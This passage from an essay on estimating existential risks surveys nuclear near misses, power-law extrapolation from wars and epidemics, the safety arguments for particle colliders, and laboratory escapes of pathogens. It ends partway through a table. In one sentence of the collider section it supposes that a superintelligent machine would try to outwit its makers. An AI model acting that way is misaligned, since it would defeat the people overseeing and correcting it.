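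Tertrais reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *“On the brink”—really?* (2017). He finds that the people in charge were nearly always prudent and that none of the technical incidents came very close to disaster. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), Gavin thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that in several of these, one person's judgement prevented disaster, often against the rules. B-59 is their best example. Its safeguard was that three officers had to agree, but the other submarines in the group required only two. If Savitsky had commanded one of those, he would have needed to persuade only one other officer.

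The reconstruction of the June 1980 alarm also casts doubt on human judgement as a safeguard. Its author finds no good reason for the escalation at 2:49 and thinks the officers followed their checklists even though sensor data already showed that there was no attack. An unexplained display from an AI system might be even harder to dismiss.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, points out that the 1979 and 1980 alarms came at fairly good moments. The same errors could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, officers convened the same kind of emergency conference over a real Soviet missile whose predicted path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*,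 1980).

In November 1983, at a time of high tension, NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed nuclear war. The CIA concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, presents documents that suggest both bluster and real worry. Elsewhere Jones argues that the Kremlin did fear imminent war, and that this greatly raised the risk of a miscalculation. In 1990 a presidential advisory board similarly concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger", in a secret report quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). But Soviet leaders could have been frightened without being close to firing, and the documents are better evidence of fear than of any plan to strike.

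A simple count of incidents can't show whether luck or safeguards prevented nuclear war. If each of the 13 incidents had a 5% chance of starting one, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was 51%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was 99%. The peaceful outcome therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one. At 95% confidence, it rules out only chances above 21% per incident.

A longer list of near misses would not automatically strengthen the case that luck prevented nuclear war. Each newly discovered incident means there were more chances of war, but because it ended without one, it is also evidence that such incidents are less dangerous than they look. American command centres held more than 3,000 conferences about possible missile launches in 1979 and 1980 alone, and all ended harmlessly. This is strong evidence about routine alarms in peacetime, but much weaker evidence about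 a false alarm during something like the Cuban missile crisis, because very few of the 3,000 happened in similar conditions.

The list is almost certainly incomplete, and Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases are not the full set. Bennett counts 13 close calls in which a weapon might have gone off by accident or without authority, and 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record the two or three computer faults a year that produced false data but did not trigger a conference. In 2025 the National Security Archive also reported that the State Department had removed documents on Able Archer from its published history.

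Some of the disagreement is about what the incidents nearly caused. If Savitsky had fired, he would probably have sunk American ships. For that to end in extinction, Kennedy would have had to retaliate with nuclear weapons, the exchange would have had to spread to cities across the world, and its after-effects would have had to kill people in places no bomb had hit. B-59 may well have come close to the first step, but the incident provides no evidence about the last, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to assume.

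### Extrapolating from past wars and epidemics

Disasters that fall short of extinction are a larger reference class. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, for example, ranks wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters by the share of the world's population they killed. Using these disasters to estimate the risk of extinction means extrapolating to a higher share than any in the data.

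The usual curve is a power law. The economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, writes the chance that a disaster's severity *S* will exceed some level *s* as

P(*S* > *s*) = *k s*^(−α)

Here *k* sets how common such disasters are overall, and the power α sets how quickly they become rarer as they get bigger. Doubling the size divides the frequency by 2^α, however large the disaster already is. Some wars have killed thousands of times as many people as others, whereas human height doesn't follow this pattern, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

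Hanson collected published values of α for deaths in many kinds of disaster. The table uses three of them, plus α = 1 for comparison. It shows what fraction of events that kill at least a million people would reach a higher death toll if the curve continued unchanged.

| Power | At least 10 million | At least 100 million | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (terrorist attacks) | 4% | 0.2% | 0.0003% |
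| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.41 (wars) | 39% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 0.26 (measles and whooping cough) | 55% | 30% | 10% |

When the power is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the few largest events. Hanson concludes that anyone willing to spend money on preventing small wars should spend far more on preventing enormous ones.

Few people would accept the right-hand column. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. With a power of 0.41, almost one in four wars at least that deadly would kill everyone. The curve implies this because it includes no information about how wars are fought or why they stop. Armies run out of soldiers, fuel and food, and governments surrender. Nuclear weapons may have removed some of these limits, but the curve is based on old wars, which can't show whether they did.

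The largest wars are also few, so the slope at that end is very uncertain. If frequency falls faster among the biggest wars than among the rest, a line fitted to all wars will overstate the chance of the very worst. Hanson acknowledges that researchers dispute whether a power law fits best, and mentions the lognormal distribution as an alternative. Two curves can fit the recorded wars about equally well and still give enormously different probabilities for a war a hundred times as large.

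Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb tried to deal with one of these problems in a 2016 study of wars over the past 2,000 years. Their raw data had such a heavy tail that the average war would have had an infinite death toll, which is impossible because the world's population is finite. They transformed the data so that no war could kill more people than exist. They found that the true average for large wars was still considerably higher than the historical average, because the worst possible wars are too rare to have shown up yet. They also found no trend in the time between large wars.

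This was partly an attack on Pinker, who had argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined. He noted that the great powers had not fought each other directly for decades, and he credited trade, democracy and changed attitudes to war. Pinker accepts that war deaths follow something like a power law and that a terrible war could still happen. But he argues that the world has changed enough to make one less likely, so the distant past is a poor guide.

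Cirillo and Taleb think it is far too early to tell whether major war has become less likely, and a simple calculation supports them. If wars that kill over 10 million people came once a century on average, there would be a 44% chance of seeing none in 81 years. Pinker would expect the long peace, but it would also be unremarkable if the risk of war had not changed. His case has to rest on the causes he describes, because the dates of the wars are not enough to show a decline.

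In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested Pinker's claim and found no evidence that wars had become less likely to escalate. He thought a war deadlier than either world war could easily happen within his readers' lifetimes. Such a war would be a global catastrophe, and his evidence that one could happen is fairly good. Estimating the risk of extinction from war, however, would still mean extrapolating well beyond the deadliest war on record.

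Epidemics raise the same difficulty. In 2020 Cirillo and Taleb found that the death tolls of major epidemics over the past 2,500 years also have a very heavy tail. But the lowest power-law exponent in Hanson's collection comes from measles and whooping cough, and using it to predict extinction assumes that a disease able to kill everyone would follow the same pattern as these childhood illnesses. A natural epidemic slows down as survivors become immune and people avoid each other. Whether a laboratory could make a germ that escapes those limits is a biological question.

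The shape of the end of the curve also makes a large difference. Hanson compared two assumptions, both using the power for wars. In the first, people hardly differ in their ability to survive, so once a disaster is strong enough to kill everyone, it does. This gives a risk of extinction of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 9.5% per century. If that rate had applied for the past 5,000 years, humanity would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving.

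In the second, people differ a lot in where they live, what they have stored and how healthy they are. A disaster barely strong enough to kill everyone under the first assumption kills half, and it has to be 99 times as strong to kill 99%. Hanson assumes that humanity needs about 100 survivors living near each other to recover. The chance of ending up with fewer is then about 1 in 500,000 a year, or 0.02% per century. Changing the assumption about how much people differ, which no past war could test, lowers the estimated risk by a factor of 500.

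For Hanson, the value of refuges depends on how much people vary in their vulnerability to disaster. If people are almost equally vulnerable, a disaster will leave either a great many survivors or none, so he sees little point in building refuges. If they vary widely, a few dozen people in a well-stocked mine could make the difference between recovery and extinction. He suggests filling refuges with people who already know how to hunt, gather and farm, because 100 survivors could not run an industrial economy.

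## Particle physics: can an experiment be shown to be safe?

People can at least try to estimate the risk of a catastrophic war or epidemic by extrapolating from smaller ones. A physics experiment that destroyed the Earth would have no smaller versions to learn from, so physicists have to judge an experiment's safety in advance, from theory and from what they can observe in space.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

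Physicists first faced this problem during the Second World War at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb started this reaction and the energy released kept it going, it would spread through the atmosphere around the world. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued against this in a report dated 1946, the year after the first test. They found that air hot enough for fusion would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out.

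Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks this analysis refuted the fear fairly definitively. But the three physicists gave no figure for the risk, and they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

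A figure still reached the public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. By her account, he had decided to stop the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent found nothing in the analysis that could produce such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

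Bethe thought that no plausible explosion could create the conditions for a runaway reaction, so there was no basis for calculating a probability. That is a good answer if the physics is right, but it gives no estimate of how likely the physics is to be wrong. Particle colliders raised the same problem fifty years later.

### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and smashes them together. Most of the worry has been about two colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei.

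At RHIC, people worried most about strangelets. Ordinary nuclei are made of two light kinds of quark, and a strangelet would also contain many of a heavier kind, the strange quark. Kent lists what would have to be true for one to destroy the Earth:

1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Some strangelets have a negative charge.
3. RHIC can make them.
4. They survive being slowed down by the surrounding matter.
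5. They then fuse with one nucleus after another, growing until they have consumed the planet.

Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, though Kent thinks the last two would be plausible if the others held. The charge matters because nuclei are positive and would repel a positive strangelet. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found one exception, inside the Sun, where gravity could overcome the repulsion. He therefore advised care with any spacecraft that might carry reused detector parts there.

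Microscopic black holes became the main worry at the LHC. Under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC can't make one, because gravity between individual particles is far too weak. A proton collision there releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes flying into each other. But in some theories space has extra dimensions, and gravity becomes much stronger over tiny distances. In 2001 the physicist Steven Giddings suggested the LHC might produce a black hole every second, according to *The Black Hole Case*, a law professor's history of the controversy (Johnson, 2009). Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 and nobody has yet observed. To be dangerous, it would have to last, stay inside the Earth and absorb matter quickly.

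The third fear is vacuum decay, the expanding bubble of more stable space on Bostrom's list, which would destroy far more than the Earth.

### What cosmic rays show

The main evidence against all three comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have hit the Earth since it formed. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares cosmic-ray collisions with those at the LHC.

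The LHC was designed to collide protons with a combined energy of 14,000 GeV, where 1 GeV is roughly the energy locked up in the mass of one proton. A cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so much of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward. If a proton with energy *E* hits another at rest, the energy available to make new particles is about

√(2 × 0.94 × *E*), with *E* in GeV

Setting this equal to 14,000 gives *E* ≈ 10^8 GeV. Astronomers have seen cosmic rays a thousand times more energetic than that.

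About 5 × 10^−14 cosmic rays with at least this energy reach each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's area (5 × 10^18 square centimetres) and its age (1.4 × 10^17 seconds) gives roughly 3.5 × 10^22 collisions. Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme more than a hundred thousand times on Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

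This argument has a gap, because what a collider makes may move much more slowly than what a cosmic ray makes. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so a black hole made in the collision would keep moving at nearly the speed of light. If it had no electric charge, it could pass straight through the Earth. Particles in the LHC collide head-on, so their momentum largely cancels, and a black hole made there might be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

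The safety argument from cosmic rays has a similar problem with strangelets. A fast strangelet might break up as the surrounding matter slowed it down, while a slow one might survive. The Moon has no atmosphere, and cosmic rays have hit its surface directly for over four billion years, but it might have survived only because any strangelets made there were moving too fast to last.

### Closing the gap with dense stars

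Ellis and colleagues accept that the speeds differ, but give several arguments against the fear of black holes. One is Hawking's argument. Another is that if quarks inside two protons can combine into a black hole, it should be able to decay back into the same kinds of particles. A third is that most black holes from such collisions would carry an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. Billions would have piled up there by now, with no visible effect.

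That leaves a black hole that is stable, uncharged and able to grow. Ellis and colleagues know of no consistent theory that allows all three, but Giddings and the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano studied the case anyway in 2008. According to Johnson's account of their results, how long the Earth would last depends on the number of dimensions, including time. With seven, it would last at least six billion years, by which time the Sun will probably have swallowed it. With five, the minimum was only 300,000 years. That is still far longer than the next hundred years, but an experiment that doomed all later generations would be an existential catastrophe.

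For the cases with five or six dimensions, Giddings and Mangano looked for stars dense enough to stop an uncharged black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays until the collisions are weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs, the collapsed remains of stars like the Sun, are less dense and may also have strong fields, but Giddings and Mangano found eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays should have made them in those eight stars too, and the stars should no longer exist.

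Johnson is uneasy that the argument relies on only eight stars, and that the evidence for five of them comes from a single paper. He also sees a pattern of physicists retreating from one safety argument to another. In 1999 they said no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. After the extra-dimension theories undermined that claim, CERN's 2003 review relied on black holes evaporating. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation, co-wrote a paper that called it an open question whether real black holes evaporate. By 2008 the safety argument relied on white dwarfs.

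Johnson overstates how far physicists retreated from the evaporation argument. Ellis and colleagues still used it in 2008, and added an argument based on stars in case it failed. Unruh told the *New York Times* that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. But Johnson is right that physicists expressed the same certainty each time their reasons changed.

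The best new evidence on strangelets came from RHIC. Ellis and colleagues report that the particles it produced fit a simple model based on temperature and on the density of protons and neutrons. That density falls as the collision energy rises, so the LHC should be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. This evidence supports the safety case for the LHC, but it wasn't available when RHIC was about to start.

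### Vacuum decay and the age of the Earth

The difference in speed doesn't weaken the cosmic-ray argument for vacuum decay, because a vacuum bubble doesn't have to stop inside anything. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees showed that a collider was much less likely to trigger vacuum decay than natural collisions in the part of the universe that could already have affected us. Since we are still here, colliders seem to be safe in this respect.

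But a vacuum decay bubble expanding at the speed of light would arrive without warning and leave no survivors. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that a typical region of space might be sterilised every 10,000 years and ours might have been lucky, since observers can exist only in regions that have survived. They wanted an upper bound on the risk that this observation selection effect could not distort.

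Researchers can assess the risk from strangelets and black holes by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay needs a different test, and one such test uses the dates when planets formed.

Suppose it strikes at random, once every τ years on average. A region then survives for *t* years with probability e^(−*t*/τ). If habitable planets form at a rate *f*(*t*) at time *t* after the Big Bang, the formation dates that observers find for their own planets will follow

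*f*(*t*) × e^(−*t*/τ)

Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but this doesn't affect the calculation if the delay follows the same pattern on planets that formed early and on those that formed late.

When τ is small, the second factor strongly favours early planets. If τ is one billion years, a planet that forms five billion years after another has only e^(−5), or 0.7%, of the earlier one's chance of lasting long enough to produce observers. Nearly all observers would then live on old planets. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. Using simulated planet formation rates, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and more than 1.1 billion at 99.9%. In other words, there is less than about one such catastrophe per billion years. (If Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, the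 correction is unnecessary, and surviving for 13.8 billion years gives about one per two billion years at 99.9%.)

To apply this to colliders, they used the Brookhaven safety report's claim that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. That puts the risk from accelerators below 1 in 10^12 a year, or 1 in 10 billion per century. This figure assumes that the factor of a thousand is right and that the natural collisions are equivalent to those in accelerators. The second assumption is much safer for vacuum decay than for slow strangelets or black holes.

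### The argument over RHIC's numbers

In 1999 Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek reviewed the risks of Brookhaven's collider at the laboratory's request, and used the Moon's survival to put an upper limit on the risk from strangelets. Three CERN theorists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, used supernovae instead. They reasoned that strangelets made in space would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, so the number of explosions astronomers see limits how many strangelets there can be.

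Kent did not dispute the theoretical arguments against strangelets, but he thought the two groups had badly misinterpreted their own numbers. Dar and colleagues put the risk of a quick catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million, and said it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk per run equalled their bound, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%.

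The Busza group said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they removed the phrase, tightened their bounds tenfold and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They also stressed that they found the theoretical case sufficient without the evidence from the Moon. Kent was troubled that Brookhaven apparently never sought fresh approval based on the revised report.

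Kent judged the bounds by multiplying them by the number of people who would die. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he recalls that many colleagues resisted even this step, and says that a bound of 2 in 100,000 allows about 100,000 expected deaths. Johnson gives a figure of 2 in 10,000 for the same dispute. The tenfold difference matches the tightening of the bounds in the revised Busza report. Both figures also seem to be twice what the report implied, because Kent made a copying error.

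| Upper bound on the risk over RHIC's ten years | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths at that risk, out of 6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | First version of the Busza report, most cautious case | 600,000 |
| 2 in 10,000 | The same bound, doubled by mistake in Kent's text until 2015 and repeated by Johnson | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | Revised Busza report, most cautious case | 60,000 |
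| 2 in 100,000 | Kent's 2026 paper | 120,000 |
| 2 in 100 million | Main bound of Dar and colleagues | 120 |

In 2000, Kent correctly gave the revised bound as 1 in 100,000. His later paper mistakenly doubled both versions of the bound, and he corrected them in July 2015. In 2009, Johnson quoted the uncorrected 2 in 10,000 as "one in 5,000". The 2026 paper's 2 in 100,000 also looks like an uncorrected figure, although it happens to match a less cautious bound in the first Busza report. The correct figure for the revised report's worst case is 60,000 expected deaths.

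Each of these figures is an upper limit on the risk, given a particular piece of evidence, rather than an estimate of how many people RHIC was likely to kill. Kent writes that if current theory is correct, the risk is exactly zero. He objected to people saying that the bounds alone were reassuring. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but Kent's comparison is hard to dismiss. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and a risk with the same expected number of deaths, plus the loss of everyone's descendants, seems at least as bad.

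The bounds were also weaker than they looked. The Busza group set each one at the level where cosmic rays would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime. At that level, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that high. To exclude a risk at 95% confidence, the bound would have to be three times as high.

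In a 2000 paper, Kent also found problems with the assumptions. RHIC collides gold with gold, but such collisions are so rare on the Moon that they give no useful bound, and the Busza group had to substitute iron for gold. The supernova argument fails if strangelets last between about a millionth of a second and about a million years, because they could then destroy the Earth even though almost none made in space would last long enough to reach a star.

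### How safe is safe enough?

Kent also tried to work out what bound would be good enough. British rules for radioactive waste called for continued efforts to reduce the risk of serious harm to groups that might number only a few people, until it fell below 1 in a million a year. He argued that applying this standard consistently to the whole world's population means a risk of catastrophe far below 1 in 10^15 a year. If people not yet born count equally, he would lower it to 1 in 10^22. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound of 1 in 10^12 is a thousand times higher than even the looser of these limits.

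Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a more lenient rule, the "asteroid test". It would accept an artificial risk smaller than the risk of extinction by asteroid, which is about 1 in a billion a year. Kent rejects this because one danger doesn't justify adding another that people could avoid. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

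A better objection from Kent's critics was that research has benefits, and some discovery might one day save a huge number of lives. Kent concedes that this could offset a tiny risk, but says RHIC's supporters should then have argued that the risk was worth taking, and they called it negligible instead. It is also doubtful that any safety argument could meet his standard, because people make mistakes far more often than once in 10^15 attempts.

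### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that doubt into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If a catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

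A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physics may be more reliable than medicine. Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately for errors in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculations. The Castle Bravo test went wrong because the model left out a reaction. Kent's doubled figure, which went uncorrected for more than a decade in a paper about careless risk estimates, is a small example of a calculation error.

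The other unknown, P(*X*|not *A*), is harder to estimate and matters just as much.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance, when the report says 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

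People often give bad arguments for true conclusions. If somebody found a mistake in the white-dwarf calculation, the LHC would still be harmless unless extra dimensions existed, black holes failed to evaporate, and other conditions also held. That is a reason to put P(*X*|not *A*) far below 1 in 1,000. But the formula doesn't determine this probability, and anyone who chooses a high value can make almost any new experiment look alarming.

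Ord and colleagues suggest strengthening the case for safety by finding more arguments. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, that brings the overall risk back down to about 2 in a billion. But even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake that ruins both arguments would raise the overall risk to about 1 in 10 million, some fifty times higher.

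Kent warns that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about RHIC are not independent, since physicists need theory to work out what a strangelet would do on the Moon. The arguments about LHC black holes are more varied. One relies on the black holes evaporating and another on evidence from white dwarfs, and either could be wrong without undermining the other. They still share some physics, so multiplying their chances of being wrong would overstate the protection they give together.

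### Who should judge

Johnson asked how a judge could handle a dispute like this. Opponents of the LHC had sued, but a federal court in Hawaii dismissed one case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN is immune from legal process in its host countries. A court that heard such a case would struggle to find neutral experts, because most people who understand the physics have careers that depend on it. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review listed CERN as their institution.

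He suggests that judges assess the people and the process rather than the equations. They would ask whether the underlying theory is too new to trust, whether the work is likely to contain mistakes, whether group loyalty or wishful thinking could have hidden a problem, and whether anyone had a motive to play down the danger. CERN did poorly in his preliminary assessment, but he takes no position on whether a court should stop the LHC.

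These are sensible questions about whether the safety argument is flawed, but they don't help a judge estimate how likely the Earth is to be destroyed if the argument is wrong. A court that used only these tests could end up stopping any large experiment at the frontier of physics, because such experiments can be expected to involve new theory, complicated papers and a small circle of experts.

Kent mainly recommends that people agree on an acceptable risk before anyone builds the machine, and that they fund serious safety research early, with experts who have no stake in the result. Physicists would then have time to test their assumptions in smaller experiments, and if the research found the risk too high, no one would have spent billions yet.

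### After the LHC

The LHC has run since 2009, and its physicists have looked for microscopic black holes and reported none. One critic, Otto Rössler, had calculated that black holes from the LHC might end the world a little more than five years after its first full-energy collisions. The LHC has now run at nearly full energy for over a decade, which is some evidence against fast-growing black holes, but not against the slow ones that Giddings and Mangano considered.

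The Large Hadron Collider's discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 made one premise of the vacuum-decay scenario more plausible. The masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that empty space may well not be in its most stable state, provided no undiscovered particles change the calculation. The same calculations imply that its current state would normally last far longer than the present age of the universe. They cover only spontaneous decay, so the reason to think a collider won't trigger decay is still that cosmic rays haven't.

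A more powerful machine would have a smaller safety margin. CERN has studied a successor to the LHC with collisions of up to about 100,000 GeV. By the earlier formula, a cosmic ray would need about 5 × 10^9 GeV to match it. Cosmic rays become roughly a hundred times rarer for each tenfold rise in energy, so the Earth has received about 3,000 times fewer of these than of those that match the LHC. The Earth's margin would shrink from more than a hundred thousand to around sixty, and further if the new machine made more collisions. The Sun and other stars would still provide a large margin, but physicists would have to redo the white-dwarf calculation at the higher energy.

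In his 2026 paper, Kent worries less about colliders. He thinks the weak arguments of 2000 would meet much stronger resistance now, and warns against being paralysed by every tiny chance of an enormous disaster. He also thinks new discoveries in particle physics are very unlikely to have any technological impact within 30 years. He is more interested in whether a theory deeper than quantum mechanics could allow much more powerful computers, and so more powerful AI. He looks at two ways this might happen and gives each about a 1% chance in the medium term. These are his personal judgements, and he expects many readers to find them high.

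### Whether physics belongs beside genetics and AI

Particle physics poses far less existential risk over the next hundred years than genetics or AI. If the purely illustrative figures in Ord and colleagues' example applied to a collider, the risk would be one in a million, about a thousand times smaller than the upper bound on natural extinction risk per century. A collider would have to be far more dangerous than that to make much difference to any estimate of total existential risk.

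The evidence on collider safety is also of a better kind than the evidence on engineered viruses or AI. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the main dispute is about how closely these match the artificial ones. New viruses arise in nature all the time, but not ones designed to kill, and there is no natural record of superintelligent machines. Colliders are also few, easy to switch off and too large for an individual to build, and a strangelet, unlike a superintelligent machine, would not try to outwit the people who made it.

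In particle physics, as in genetics and AI, the experts who take the risk are often the only people able to check whether it is safe. The RHIC reviewers probably reached the right conclusion, but their published reasoning contained elementary mistakes about probability. They could also check their answer against the Moon, the planets and the stars, and nobody assessing an engineered virus or an AI system will have that check.

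## Genetics: engineered organisms and laboratory accidents

Collider physicists could cite the Moon's survival under cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but no such evidence exists for an engineered germ. Biologists do have a record of real accidents, which the physicists lacked, and about fifty years' experience of altering genes.

The main worry, for Joy as well, is that engineered organisms can replicate themselves. A chemical leak thins out as it spreads, but a germ multiplies, so one infected technician could start a pandemic. Covid-19 spread from one city to most of the world within months. Falling costs add to the worry. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs under $1,000. Making DNA has also become much cheaper, so small laboratories can do work that once needed a large one. Rees calls a biological disaster caused by mistake "bioerror".

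### The Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Other scientists feared the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks.

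About 140 people, mostly scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. They also agreed not to do a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

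Nobody has traced an epidemic to ordinary recombinant DNA work, which thousands of laboratories now do and which supplies most of the world's insulin. Either the alarm was false or the precautions prevented an epidemic. If strict rules had been preventing disasters, some should have happened after the rules were relaxed, and none did. This is good evidence that most gene-splicing was much safer than people feared in 1974. It is much weaker evidence about the experiments that scientists agreed not to do, or about later ones that deliberately made a virus spread more easily. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was running a large secret programme to develop them.

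### What has escaped so far

The pandemic most likely to have been caused by people is an influenza that appeared in northeast China in May 1977 and spread around the world. It was mild and mostly affected people under about 25, because older people had been exposed to the strain before it died out in 1957. Its genes almost exactly matched those of samples from about 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it circulates, so this virus had probably been kept in a freezer for most of the time since then.

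How the virus got out is less clear. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* lists a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial as the most likely explanation. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental release as a fact, but according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* nobody has confirmed it. Whether the virus came from an accident or a trial, the pandemic would count as one that people caused, but a vaccine trial in the 1970s would be weak evidence about the safety of today's high-security laboratories.

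Smaller escapes are better documented. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 accidental exposures to dangerous germs between 1975 and 2016. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, and outbreaks of SARS, a relative of Covid-19, linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Few people died as a result of these exposures. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven led to infections, and none of the infected workers died or passed the germ on.

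Test kits containing an old pandemic influenza strain were sent by mistake to laboratories in 18 countries. In April 2005, health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* notes that nobody born since 1968 would have been immune. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* found no sign of infection among a small number of exposed staff. The recipients had no reason to take special care with a routine shipment, so safeguards in the laboratory where the strain was normally kept would not have helped.

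### The odds of starting a pandemic

In 2012 two research groups reported altering a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The virus rarely passes from person to person in nature, but it has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. The experiments caused an outcry, and in 2014 the White House paused funding for such work.

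Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with an illustrative calculation. They began with 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at American laboratories handling dangerous germs, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They multiplied this rate by the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak and by the number of people it might kill.

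| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
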